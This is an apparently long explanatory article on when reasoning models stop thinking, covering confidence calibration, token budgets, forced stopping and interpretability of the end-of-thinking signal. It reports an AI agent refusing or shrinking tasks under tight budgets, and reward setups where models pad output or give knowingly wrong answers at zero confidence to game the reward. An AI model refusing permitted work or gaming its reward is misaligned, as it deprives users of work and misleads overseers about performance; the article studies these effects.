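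The effect is probably smaller in practice than in these examples. Neighboring checks share most of the same trace, so ten of them give fewer than ten independent chances of a lucky reading. Checking more often still makes the effect larger. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) notes that individual readings can be noisy and that developers often smooth them. One type of probe described in *TERMINATOR* averages its scores over several consecutive steps. Averaging makes lucky readings rarer, but the rule still selects the highest ones. It is more reliable to run the whole stopping rule on questions with known answers, count the errors among the answers it produces, and set the threshold accordingly.

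A model that stops by itself doesn't necessarily follow such a rule. Hosseini and colleagues tracked answer-token confidence in 480 traces by NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-8B on competition mathematics. Once confidence was high, further thinking improved accuracy little on average, but the model wrote a median of 1,766 more tokens after its confidence first reached 0.95, and often more than 10,000. Most of those tokens probably waste a waiting user's time, though they do allow confidence that was high by chance to fall before the model answers.

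Ending the trace from outside removes that protection. In *When Is Thinking Enough?*, Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested three variants of one early-exit method on MATH-500. The variant that used only the confidence of a trial answer was the least accurate. Ordinary overconfidence would also produce that result, so the result doesn't show how much of the problem comes from selection. Researchers could separate the two by measuring calibration on the same traces at fixed points and at the points where the rule stops.

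### Rewarding honest confidence

A training reward that depends only on the final answer gives a model no reason to be honest about its confidence. Damani and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), have the model state a confidence q with its answer and add a penalty based on the Brier score:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right. If its stated confidence is 70%, its expected reward is 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49. If its stated confidence is 100%, the penalty averages 0.30 and the expected reward drops to 0.40. Whatever the model's chance of being right, its expected reward is highest when its stated confidence matches that chance. With a matching confidence, a model with a chance p of being right has an expected reward of p², so getting more answers right still raises the reward.

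Some other penalties reward honesty but undermine accuracy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Brier penalty is safe because it can never exceed 1, a limit that a logarithmic penalty lacks. Suppose the reward is c (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) plus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual outcome. A model with less than about a 65% chance of being right then earns more by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues saw this happen on a toy prediction task, where the model trained with the logarithmic penalty gave an invalid answer at zero confidence almost every time. Its calibration was nearly perfect, but its accuracy was zero. With the Brier penalty, the model got 34.4% right, with an expected calibration error of 0.02.

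Finlay and colleagues extended the approach in 2026 by asking the model for its confidence twice, once before the thinking and once after the answer. The two figures need different targets in training. If a model solves a question in six of eight attempts, its confidence beforehand should be 75% in all eight, because the outcome of each attempt is still unknown. Its confidence afterwards should be as close as possible to 100% in the six successful attempts and 0% in the other two. A large drop from the first figure to the second suggests that something went wrong in that trace.

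The second figure is also measured at the model's own stopping point. Training compares it with the answers the model gives after deciding to stop, so any overconfidence caused by the model's choice of when to stop should also lower the reward. On a set of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had an ECE 52.5% lower than the best method that asked for confidence only once, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best. It also had the lowest ECE and Brier score on GPQA and a trivia set, neither of which was used in training. These results apply to traces that the model ends itself. If a developer later adds a cap or an early exit, the answers come from different stopping points and the calibration needs testing again.

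Training on confidence can also change when a model stops. Hosseini and colleagues used 600 mathematics problems to train four small models to predict their own answer-token confidence at points along their traces. Although nothing in the training rewarded shorter reasoning, the models then wrote 10% to 19% fewer tokens on average across five benchmarks, including science and coding, with no statistically significant change in accuracy. Shuffling the confidence labels weakened or removed the effect, so learning about confidence seems to have shortened the traces. The training targets were the models' own token probabilities, not whether the answers were right, so the result doesn't show that the models became more honest.

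### Acting on a confident answer

The kind of question is a better guide to whether a model's confidence is justified than the length of its thinking. For a calculation or a piece of code, long thinking may include real checks, so high confidence afterwards is some evidence that the answer is right. For an obscure fact, long thinking may have only elaborated on a guess, so the user needs a source. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models seldom state a confidence below 55%, so a low figure is an unusually clear warning for either kind of question.

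Mei and colleagues gave each model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model, then asked the copy to find flaws and state a new confidence in the original answer. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

Organizations that ask many similar questions can do better by recording the model's stated confidence and whether each answer was right. If a model states 90% confidence in 50 answers and 35 are right, its true rate is almost certainly well below 90%, and the organization can treat "90%" as roughly 70%. Hobor and colleagues made a similar correction, using 30% of their questions to calculate how much to widen each model's ranges. On the remaining questions, the widened ranges contained the true value close to 95% of the time in most cases. The record has to come from the same model, effort setting and type of question, because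 changing any of these can change where the model stops and how confident it is at that point.

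## Testing whether the model keeps to a token budget

A user who knows roughly how much thinking a question is worth can try to set the amount in advance with a token budget. Developers use "budget" for three arrangements.

| Arrangement | How it works | Can the model overrun it? |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The prompt asks for a certain amount of thinking | Yes |
| Trained limit | The prompt asks, and training has rewarded the model for complying | Yes, but it has learned not to |
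| Cut-off | Software counts the tokens and ends the thinking | No |

A test has to measure separately whether the length follows the budget and whether the answers are good, because cutting the model off at the budget scores perfectly on length even if it leaves no answer.

### Asking for a number of tokens

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, asked two Qwen3 models to keep their thinking within 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens on GSM8K, the set of elementary-school word problems. The measure was

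adherence error = (tokens used − tokens requested) / tokens requested

The error is the average number of tokens the model used minus the number requested, divided by the number requested. It is zero when the two numbers match and positive when the model overruns. When Verma asked Qwen3-8B for 256 tokens, it used 433 on average, so its error was (433 − 256) / 256, or +69%.

| Model | Requested | Used | Adherence error | Accuracy |
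|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 256 | 433 | +69% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 512 | 667 | +30% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 735 | −28% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 256 | 397 | +55% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 512 | 479 | −6% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,024 | 565 | −45% | 96.7% |

Verma thinks each problem pulls the model towards a particular length, whatever the prompt requests. Data from *The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) support this. With a cap of 2,048 tokens and no requested length, Qwen3-8B averaged 744 tokens on the same benchmark, answers included. It used almost the same number when Verma asked for 1,024.

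But Qwen3-8B did use 41% fewer tokens when asked to keep to the smallest budget than when given the largest, and its accuracy didn't fall. Verma concludes that the request failed to control costs, which is true for anyone who needs a guaranteed limit. A user waiting for the answer to the earlier $2 question would still save about 6 cents by asking for 256 tokens instead of 1,024.

The table also shows why a test needs more than one budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B appears to keep to a budget of 512 tokens only because it tends to write about that much anyway.

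In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) tested a much wider range of token limits on Qwen3-14B. As the announced limit rose from 512 tokens to 16,384, the median trace on GPQA's science questions grew only from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925. The share of traces within the limit rose from 1.9% to 99.2%, but only because the limit had risen above the length the model would have written anyway.

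A better measure is the slope of the logarithm of trace length against the logarithm of the budget. A slope of 1 means that doubling the budget doubles the length, and a slope of 0 means that the budget has no effect. The slope on GPQA was 0.012, so doubling the budget lengthened the trace by less than 1%. Adding the budget request, which also asked for concise reasoning, shortened traces by 12% to 17%, so the model responded to the request for brevity but hardly at all to the size of the budget.

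Carlon and colleagues also tested whether a simple classifier could read the announced budget from the model's internal activations. The classifier was over 90% accurate at the end of the prompt, but mostly did no better than chance once the reasoning began. This doesn't prove that the number was lost, since the model could still access the prompt, but there is little sign that the model kept track of it.

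Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *s1* that their model couldn't reliably count tokens, even after training that stated a token limit. When they limited the number of reasoning steps instead, the model wrote fewer but longer steps, so the total number of tokens barely changed.

### Training the model to follow a limit

Reinforcement learning works better. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, took a small model with 1.5 billion parameters and a set of 40,000 mathematics questions. To each question they added "Think for n tokens", with n drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. They rewarded each attempt by

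reward = c − α · |n − tokens used|

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is 0.0003, so missing the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction lowers the reward by 0.3. If the prompt asks for 2,000 tokens and the model solves the problem in 500, its reward is 0.55 if it stops there and 1 if it pads its response to 2,000. The resulting model, L1-Exact, learned to think for longer than a problem required when the prompt asked it to.

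Most users want a ceiling rather than an exact length, so Aggarwal and Welleck trained the model further with a second reward:

reward = c · clip(α · (n − tokens used) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The "clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1. A right answer exactly at the limit earns 0.5, and a wrong answer earns nothing. If α is again 0.0003, a right answer earns 0.8 when it is 1,000 tokens under the limit and 0.2 when it is 1,000 tokens over. Overrunning by 1,000 tokens gives a higher expected reward than stopping at the limit only if it makes a right answer more than two and a half times as likely. Training therefore pushes this version, L1-Max, to be brief, but its limit is soft.

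On mathematics, L1-Exact's average length was within about 3% of the target. That average understates how far individual answers missed, because overruns and underruns cancel out. If a model asked for 500 tokens writes 100 on one question and 900 on the next, its average error is zero, though it missed by 80% both times. Verma's averages have the same weakness. The root-mean-square error prevents this cancellation by squaring the misses before averaging them. For L1-Exact it was 18%, and longer training reduced it to 10%.

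The model's ability to keep to a token budget carried over only partly to other subjects. The average error was 21% on general reasoning and 41% on general knowledge, where the largest errors occurred when questions that needed little thought had large budgets.

The models lost little accuracy by following the limit. L1-Exact scored about 1% below a version of the same model trained with the same 4,000-token window but no length targets. L1-Max matched that version and often beat L1-Exact with as few as half the tokens. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, both were 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than the original model with its thinking cut off.

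These results come from one small model and short budgets, but larger developers have adopted the idea. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), on a model from the Korean company Naver, describes training with both L1 rewards and limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. According to Raschka, Moonshot also trained its Kimi models with rewards tied to a token budget.

### Forcing the thinking to stop or continue

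Muennighoff and colleagues control how long a model thinks with a method they call budget forcing. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Gemini model. To enforce a maximum length, their software adds the end-of-thinking marker, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:", when the trace reaches the limit. To enforce a minimum, it blocks the marker when the model tries to stop and adds the word "Wait" instead. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to answer. After "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and found three.

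The researchers define control as the share of test runs in which the thinking stayed within the set limits. Budget forcing scored 100%, which was guaranteed because the software ends the thinking itself. Stating a token limit in the prompt scored 40%, but that is only two out of five runs.

Forcing the model to continue helped much less than the raspberry example suggests. The table shows what happened when the software blocked the marker twice.

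| Benchmark | Model stops by itself | After two forced "Waits" | Extra right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 53.3% | 1 of 30 |
| MATH500 | 93.0% | 93.0% | 0 of 500 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 57.6% | 59.6% | 4 of 198 |

More forcing raised the AIME score to 56.7%, which meant solving one more problem. The gains then levelled off, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into loops. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaced "Wait" with a token trained to extend thinking. The trained token beat "Wait" where "Wait" already helped, but gave no significant benefit elsewhere.

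A sudden cut-off can also interrupt the model halfway through a calculation. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) gives the model a chance to finish by making the end-of-thinking marker more likely once the model has used about 95% of its budget, and forcing the marker only at the limit.

NVIDIA also trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on reasoning traces that were cut at random points but kept their original answers. According to Raschka, NVIDIA excluded the inserted marker from what the model learned to predict, so the model didn't learn to interrupt itself at random points. The original answers came from complete traces, so the model also practiced stating conclusions that its visible reasoning hadn't reached. This may make it better at guessing, but it could also make it overconfident, so its calibration needs testing at the cut-off.

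### When a cut-off helps and when it hurts

Cut-offs help most when the model would otherwise never have answered. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) call a response an "overflow" if it uses its entire token allowance on the reasoning trace and contains no answer. They gave seven downloadable models about 32,000 tokens for each programming task. On the harder task sets, several models overflowed more than half the time.

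In 94% of the overflows, the model was repeating itself in a loop, but 99% of the responses that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and still reached an answer contained no loop. Length alone therefore doesn't show whether a very long trace is productive or hopeless. Twist and colleagues had the models always pick the top-scoring token, which may have made loops harder to escape.

They then compared asking models to keep their reasoning short with cutting it off. Asking for at most 8,000 tokens of reasoning substantially reduced the share of traces over that limit in only one of the seven models, from 36% to 22%. Cutting off the reasoning worked better for models that often ran too long. With its best cut-off, NVIDIA's CodeReason-7B increased the share of tasks it solved by almost 20 percentage points. A small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output cut its use from about 300,000 tokens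 per correct answer to 61,000.

An early cut-off lowers accuracy when the model is still making progress. Thinking raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 25 and 30 points on the two sets of competitive programming problems, where larger budgets often continued to help. On short questions about what a piece of code does, the Qwen models got most of the benefit from the first few thousand tokens. No single cut-off suited every model and task. Twist and colleagues chose the best cut-offs after seeing the results, so a developer who has to choose in advance should expect smaller gains.

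A cap shared by the trace and the answer causes a different problem, because a long trace leaves no room for the answer. Nie and colleagues call the resulting loss the coupling tax. They split accuracy under a cap of b tokens into two parts:

accuracy(b) = F(b) · α_c + (1 − F(b)) · α_t

F(b) is the share of responses that finish within the cap, α_c is the accuracy of those that finish, and α_t is the accuracy of those that the cap truncates. With Qwen3-8B on GSM8K and a cap of 512 tokens, 37.4% of responses finished, and 99.0% of those were right. Of the rest, 31.8% were right. That gives

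0.374 · 99.0% + 0.626 · 31.8% = 56.9%

The same model scored 93.1% under the same cap with thinking switched off. The 36.2-point difference is worth 72 cents on the $2 question.

The formula also shows how many responses must finish before thinking catches up. If A is the accuracy without thinking, the two are equal when

F(b) = (A − α_t) / (α_c − α_t) = (93.1 − 31.8) / (99.0 − 31.8) ≈ 91%

In the experiment, thinking caught up at a cap of 2,048 tokens. The 91% is only a rough guide, because both accuracies change with the cap. Responses to easy questions tend to finish first, which partly explains why finished responses did so well at 512 tokens. The accuracy of truncated responses also depends on how the grading software extracts an answer. At a cap of 256 tokens, Nie and colleagues scored Qwen3-8B at 18.0% with thinking on, while Verma scored it at 8.4%. The gap may arise because Nie and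 colleagues' software accepts the last number in an unfinished trace.

Larger models' scores fell more because their traces were longer. With 512 tokens and thinking on, Qwen3.5-27B finished only 0.7% of its responses and scored 18.4%, compared with 95.5% with thinking off.

The remedy is to give the answer its own token allowance. Nie and colleagues first had the model try each question without thinking. If that attempt hit its cap, the model tried again with thinking. If the thinking cap cut off this second attempt, a separate pass without thinking produced an answer from the unfinished trace; otherwise, the second attempt's own answer counted. With a thinking cap of 2,048 tokens, this procedure was 12.2 points more accurate on MATH-500 than the same procedure with one cap shared by thinking and the answer. At 4,096 tokens, more traces finished without being cut off, and the advantage was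 2.2 points.

A shared cap can also distort comparisons between models. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 10% of AIME 2025 problems with an average of 2,020 tokens, and a Kimi model solved none with an average of exactly 2,048. Those averages suggest that a cap of 2,048 tokens cut off most attempts. The researchers' own small models, which could use up to 8,192 tokens, solved as many as 33%. The scores show how badly a strong model can do under a tight cap, but not which model is better at mathematics.

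### Does a budget bring the answer forward?

When a model produces a shorter trace, it may have reached its answer sooner, or it may have done the same work in the same order and left out the end. To distinguish between these possibilities, Carlon and colleagues ran the same question with and without an instruction, cut both traces at the same point and compared the answers.

Announcing a token limit made no consistent difference to Qwen3-14B's accuracy at a given point. Announcing the true cut-off instead of a different number also didn't help, changing accuracy by −0.2 points (95% interval −1.0 to +0.6).

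Telling the model to reason concisely and prioritize an early usable answer worked better. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, accuracy at 512 tokens rose from 59.7% to 63.5%. Most of the gain seems to have come from finishing sooner, since the share of questions the model had completed correctly by then rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. But accuracy also rose by 2.7 points on questions the model had not finished with or without the instruction, so the model was also reaching useful conclusions earlier. At 2,048 tokens, the overall gain was only 1.0 point and may have been due to chance.

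Lower effort settings on OpenAI's gpt-oss models also gave better early answers, mainly because the model had already finished. High effort could still be more accurate if the model was allowed to run to the end. But after finishing at low or medium effort, the model gave the right option a probability below 0.01% in 21% to 36% of cases, depending on the model, benchmark and setting. For high-effort traces cut at the same length, the range was 0.2% to 12%. A user who relies on the model's confidence could therefore be worse off with the early answer from a lower effort setting, even though it is right more often.

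### Budgets that agents can see

Agents need a budget for a whole task, which may involve many separate requests. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a test feature that gives recent Claude models such a budget, covering thinking, tool calls, tool results and written output. Anthropic's servers insert a running countdown into the conversation, so the model doesn't have to count its own tokens. In Anthropic's example, an agent with 100,000 tokens checks code for security problems. It uses 5,000 tokens on the first request, 6,800 on the second (including 2,800 of tool output) and 7,200 on the third, which leaves 81,000 on the countdown.

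The countdown is advisory, and Claude may exceed it to finish an action that would be disruptive to interrupt. Developers who need a firm limit can set a maximum for each request, which cuts off the response even if it is unfinished. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a less abrupt hard limit, set in dollars, for agents that run on the company's own platform. When the cost reaches the limit, the current request finishes and the session pauses. Raising the limit lets the agent resume without losing its work.

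There is little evidence on how agents behave as the countdown runs low. In June 2026, Anthropic warned in its guide that a budget clearly too small for the task could make Claude refuse the task, drastically reduce its scope or stop early with a partial result. The example was a coding task of several hours with a budget of 20,000 tokens, the smallest the system accepts. By the end of November, the guide listed more supported models and no longer included the warning. Its removal doesn't show that the behavior has stopped, and neither version includes measurements.

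Whether such a refusal is bad depends on the task. A half-finished software migration may be worse than none, so refusing at the start is better than running out of tokens midway. Refusing a literature search is harder to justify, because partial results are still useful. Some early stops may also be caused by miscounted tokens. Anthropic warned in June that if a developer's software subtracts the tokens already used and also resends the full conversation, the countdown falls too quickly and Claude finishes early.

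In the closest experiment, Carlon and colleagues had a Qwen model continue from reasoning that had led to a wrong answer. More thinking corrected some of these answers, but telling the model how many tokens remained gave no consistent benefit. The tasks were single questions, so the result is weak evidence about agents working with a live countdown.

### A test procedure

The following procedure measures adherence to the token budget separately from answer quality. It works whether the limit is requested or trained, and step 4 also tests a cut-off.

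1. **Find the model's usual length.** Run at least 100 typical questions several times, with no budget and a cap high enough that almost every response finishes. Record the length and accuracy.
2. **Choose the budgets.** Use at least four, from about a quarter of the median length to twice the median. Run the same questions with each one.
3. **Score obedience.** For each budget, report the average adherence error, the root-mean-square error and the share of responses over the limit. Then calculate the slope across all the budgets. Count the answer's tokens as well as the trace's, because the model may move its reasoning into the answer.
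4. **Score the answers.** Cut the traces from step 1 at each budget, with a separate allowance for the answer, and compare their accuracy with that of the budgeted runs at the same point. Record how many runs had finished with a right answer, how many of the unfinished ones gave a right answer when cut, and how well confidence matched accuracy.
5. **For agents, read the failures.** Count refusals, reduced tasks and partial results separately, then repeat the failed tasks with a larger budget. If they succeed, the first budget was probably too small.

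If the slope is near zero, the number in the prompt has almost no effect, and a user with a firm limit needs a cut-off. If the model keeps to its budgets but does no better than its ordinary traces cut at the same points, the budget makes token use predictable without making the thinking more efficient. That may be enough for an overnight job, but a person waiting at a screen would gain more from a model that reaches its answer sooner.

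## Finding what triggers the stop inside the model

Changing the token limit in Qwen3-14B's prompt hardly changes how long it thinks, so something else must determine when it stops. The trigger might be an answer the model has just written, an internal sign that the answer is right, or a length set before it began thinking. Researchers have looked for all three in downloadable models, whose internal activations they can read and alter.

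### Tracing the marker's score

The July 2026 LessWrong study that found the sudden jump in the end-of-thinking marker's score also examined which parts of the model produce it. It mostly used Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 28 layers, on the GSM8K word problems.

Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block called an MLP, which processes the information at the current token. Both add their output to a running list of numbers. Leaving out a final rescaling, the marker's score is a weighted sum of that list:

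z = w · (h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + … + a₂₈ + m₂₈)

Here h₀ represents the current token, a and m are the outputs of each layer's attention heads and MLP, and w is the marker's own weights. Because the score is a sum, it splits into one contribution per component. When the model stopped, the MLP in layer 27 supplied about 40% of the marker's score, and the top eight components, mostly MLPs, supplied 71%. The study's author calls these components and the layers that feed them the "termination circuit".

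Attention heads contributed very little directly. But an MLP can't access earlier text on its own, so any information it uses from that text must have come through attention heads in earlier layers.

The author then disabled the top four MLPs at the ends of sentences. The model could no longer stop, but its reasoning stayed coherent, so these MLPs matter much more for stopping than for reasoning in general. In another test, the author copied the internal state from the real stopping point to an earlier sentence end, and the decision to stop carried over in about 99% of cases. This is less surprising than it looks, because the state late in the network largely determines the next token, so copying enough of it would carry over almost any choice of token.

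### Inserting the answer early

To find out what the circuit responds to, the author inserted the model's final answer sentence, such as "So the final answer is 723", in the middle of the trace. This required knowing when the answer had settled. The author therefore used truncation probing, cutting the trace off at different points and forcing the model to answer, to find the earliest point from which the answer was right and stayed right. The accuracy of these forced answers collapsed when the author swapped in reasoning from a different problem, so the model wasn't answering from the question alone.

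| Inserted sentence | Traces in which the marker became the top choice |
|---|---|
| The model's own right answer, after it had settled | 94% |
| The same sentence with a different number | 8% |
| The model's own right answer, before it had settled | 16% |
| The answer to a different problem | 19% |
| A random sentence with no answer | 0% |

The author concludes that the circuit checks a stated answer against one the model has already computed, and does not measure whether the model has thought enough. The model does not have to state its answer early, so it may keep reasoning long after it could have answered.

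The first half of that conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. In a word problem, the number 723 may appear in the working well before the final sentence, so the circuit might be matching the inserted answer to a number in the text rather than one that exists only in the model's activations. Repeating the test on traces where the number had not yet appeared would help show which explanation is right. The wrong-number test also can't rule out that the model judges whether its reasoning is sufficient, since a model that did so would have good reason to continue after a wrong answer. The better evidence against such a judgment is that the marker's score stayed very low after the answer had settled, until the model wrote the answer down.

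Other models show a similar link between stating an answer and stopping. Koh and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model often put its answer in the requested box immediately before the marker that ends its thinking. When software inserted that marker early, a boxed answer rarely came before it. If the model then kept reasoning and produced a second marker, a boxed answer frequently came just before that one. Strengthening the model's attention to the inserted marker removed most of this extra reasoning. Accuracy on the 99 affected MATH-500 problems fell from 91.9% to 79.8%, which suggests the extra reasoning had been useful, but accuracy on the other problems rose enough to offset the loss.

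The mechanism a model uses to check its answers may be small. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained a model to combine given numbers into a target number. Disabling as few as three attention heads could stop it from verifying its solutions. The target was in the prompt, so the model had an explicit number to compare against.

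The LessWrong post gives two figures for how early the answer settles. Its summary says that for most solved problems this happens about halfway through the trace, while the main text gives a median of around 30% and calls the remaining 70% largely overthinking. Both could be true, because if half of the answers have settled by the 30% mark, more than half will have settled by the midpoint. Studies of other models report figures closer to half. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found that about 50% of reasoning tokens came after the last change in the trial answer, similar to the share reported in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*. Answers may settle earlier on GSM8K because its problems are easy.

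### Why steering gave mixed results

If the decision to stop depended on a single quantity that built up during the trace, researchers should be able to trigger a stop by steering. Steering means adding a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the model's activations as it runs. None of the directions the LessWrong author tried made the model stop at an ordinary sentence end, and the best produced only about 20% of the effect of copying the full internal state. Steering worked better just after the model had stated an answer, and strong steering could partly override the check on the number.

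*The Halt Vector* (2026) reports more success with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Its steering direction is the average activation after the model settles on an answer, minus the average before. The paper notes that this direction also separates late positions in a trace from early ones, so steering pushes the model towards committing to an answer and stopping, as it usually does at the end of a trace.

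The two results are compatible. Steering over many tokens may lead a model to write its answer, which then triggers the marker, whereas the LessWrong test checked for the marker immediately. If so, the easiest way to make a model stop sooner is to get it to state a candidate answer earlier, as the LessWrong author recommends. That fits Carlon and colleagues' finding that asking for an early usable answer worked better than announcing a token limit.

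### Does the model already know when to stop?

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, argue that it does, and that ordinary sampling hides this knowledge. They start from a simple measure of waste:

ratio of the first correct step = step where the right answer first appears / total steps

In one paper's main example, the model reached the right answer after 500 tokens and wrote another 452. In each of three small models, more than half of the correct responses to MATH-500 problems had a ratio below 1, meaning the model kept writing after it first reached the right answer. The extra text may be very short, since a 20-line trace that gives its answer on line 19 and adds a closing remark scores 0.95. The model may also change its answer after first reaching the right one. In an example from *Settle* (2026), Qwen3-4B could give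 the right answer to a pie-chart problem after 1,235 tokens, but its answer then changed and didn't settle until token 1,573.

The main evidence comes from a search through possible traces:

1. The software keeps m unfinished traces and considers the 2m most probable next tokens for each. With m = 4, that makes 32 candidates.
2. It scores each candidate by the average log-probability of all its tokens so far and keeps the best m.
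3. As soon as the end-of-thinking marker appears among the candidates, it accepts that trace and has the model answer.

Huang and colleagues tried this with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 100 MATH-500 problems. They also tested a version that scored candidates by their latest token alone.

| Method | Accuracy | Thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.84 | 3,126 |
| Search, scoring the whole trace | **0.92** | 2,213 |
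| Search, scoring the latest token | 0.79 | 1,712 |
| The same, accepting the marker only in the top half of next tokens | 0.89 | 2,176 |

The 29% saving is more convincing than the gain in accuracy. In the paper's later training experiments, the same model scored 91.6% on all 500 problems before any extra training, so the 0.84 may reflect the sampling settings, the 10,000-token limit or an unlucky choice of problems.

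The new search's token savings depended on accepting the marker at the first opportunity. Keeping the most probable traces was not enough, as a comparison in the paper's appendix shows. Standard beam search also keeps the most probable traces, but it can discard a finished trace in favor of an unfinished one. With Qwen3-8B, beam search averaged 4,655 tokens per response, compared with 4,526 for random sampling and 2,946 for the new search.

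Accepting the first trace to finish shortens thinking even if the model stops at random. In the earlier example, a model with a 5% chance of stopping at each paragraph break writes an average of 20 paragraphs. If four independent traces run side by side, the first finishes after an average of 1 / (1 − 0.95⁴), or about 5.4 paragraphs. The effect is smaller in the search because its candidates share much of their text. Choosing short traces doesn't necessarily lower accuracy. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the shortest of several responses from QwQ-32B was two percentage points more accurate than a random one and used 31% fewer tokens.

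Still, the marker's rank among the candidate next tokens does seem to carry some information about good places to stop, which random sampling often passes over. When the search scored whole traces, requiring the marker to rank in the top half of next tokens made almost no difference, so it usually ranked high as soon as it appeared. Deciding well when to stop would also require weighing the expected gain from more thinking against the time and computation it would take. A sharper test would cut ordinary traces where the marker first ranks high, then compare their accuracy with that of traces cut at the same lengths without using the marker.

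### Training on the shorter traces

Huang and colleagues then built a faster version of the search, called SAGE, which extends traces by whole reasoning steps instead of single tokens. In their training method, SAGE-RL, two of the eight attempts at each question come from SAGE and six from ordinary sampling. The reward doesn't change. The table compares accuracy and average response length after training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, with and without the SAGE attempts.

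| Model and benchmark | Before | Ordinary training | With SAGE attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, MATH-500 | 91.6%, 3,871 tokens | 92.0%, 3,219 | 93.0%, 2,141 |
| DeepSeek 7B, AIME 2025 | 37.1%, 12,540 tokens | 38.4%, 10,123 | 38.0%, 6,583 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 94.4%, 5,640 tokens | 93.6%, 4,470 | 95.0%, 3,015 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 67.3%, 18,342 tokens | 66.6%, 13,981 | 66.6%, 10,052 |

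Ordinary training already shortened the responses, so the fair comparison is between the last two columns. The SAGE attempts cut length by a further 28% to 35% with little change in accuracy. This saved the DeepSeek model 1,078 tokens per response on MATH-500, worth about 21 cents to the user waiting for the answer to the $2 question. After training, the models also stopped right after the first correct answer more often.

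The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* reports that, on average, accuracy rose 2.1% and token use fell 44.1%. It also reports that Qwen3-8B halved its output length on AIME 2025 without losing accuracy, but the accuracy of that version, which was trained with a different algorithm, fell from 67.3% to 66.0%. A difference that small could easily be chance.

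These results show that a model can learn to stop sooner from examples of short, correct traces. They are weaker evidence about what the original model represented internally, because training changed the model.

### Internal signs of a right answer

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for a signal in a model's activations that an intermediate answer is correct. They split reasoning traces wherever words such as "wait" marked a new line of reasoning, and had another model label the intermediate answer in each piece as right or wrong. They then trained a small probe to predict that label from the activations at the end of the piece.

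The probes worked well on mathematics. On MATH, the probe for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.84. Across six models and four sets of questions, expected calibration error was 0.10 or lower in 21 of 24 cases. Stopping at the first high-scoring answer cut the Llama model's token use by 19% with no loss of accuracy. The model had therefore been continuing past answers that the probe could identify from its activations as probably right.

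The signal was less reliable on other material. On logic puzzles, the Llama probe's AUROC was only 0.67 even after training on similar puzzles. A probe trained on MATH ranked answers to the harder AIME problems fairly well, but its calibration error rose to 0.28, so a stopping threshold chosen on MATH would have been wrong for AIME.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a probe could predict whether an answer would be right before the model had written it. Accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece of reasoning and 79% at the end. But about 77% of this model's intermediate answers were right, so guessing "right" every time would have done nearly as well as the best probe. AUROC avoids that problem, but a probe could still score well on it by recognizing easy questions rather than right answers. Comparing right and wrong answers within the same trace would be a stricter test.

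Even a perfect probe of this kind would give only half the information needed to decide when to stop, because it doesn't show whether more thinking would improve the answer. Zhou and colleagues show that a sound forecast of whether the final answer will be right isn't enough by itself either, because it has no predictable upward or downward drift, whether further thinking helps or hurts.

### Length set at the start

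When a model stops reasoning seems to be partly set before it writes a word. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded activations at the token that opens the reasoning trace and used them to predict the trace's length. On MATH problems, predicted and actual lengths had a correlation of 0.84 in one DeepSeek model, so the predictions accounted for about 71% of the variation in length.

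They also subtracted the average activation on the easiest problems from the average on harder ones. The resulting vectors pointed in nearly the same direction at every level of difficulty, but they grew longer as the problems got harder. Adding a little of this direction lengthened the thinking. Subtracting it raised the marker's score and shortened the thinking without changing the length of the final answer. Shorter thinking generally lowered accuracy, but on the easiest problems the researchers could remove many tokens without harm.

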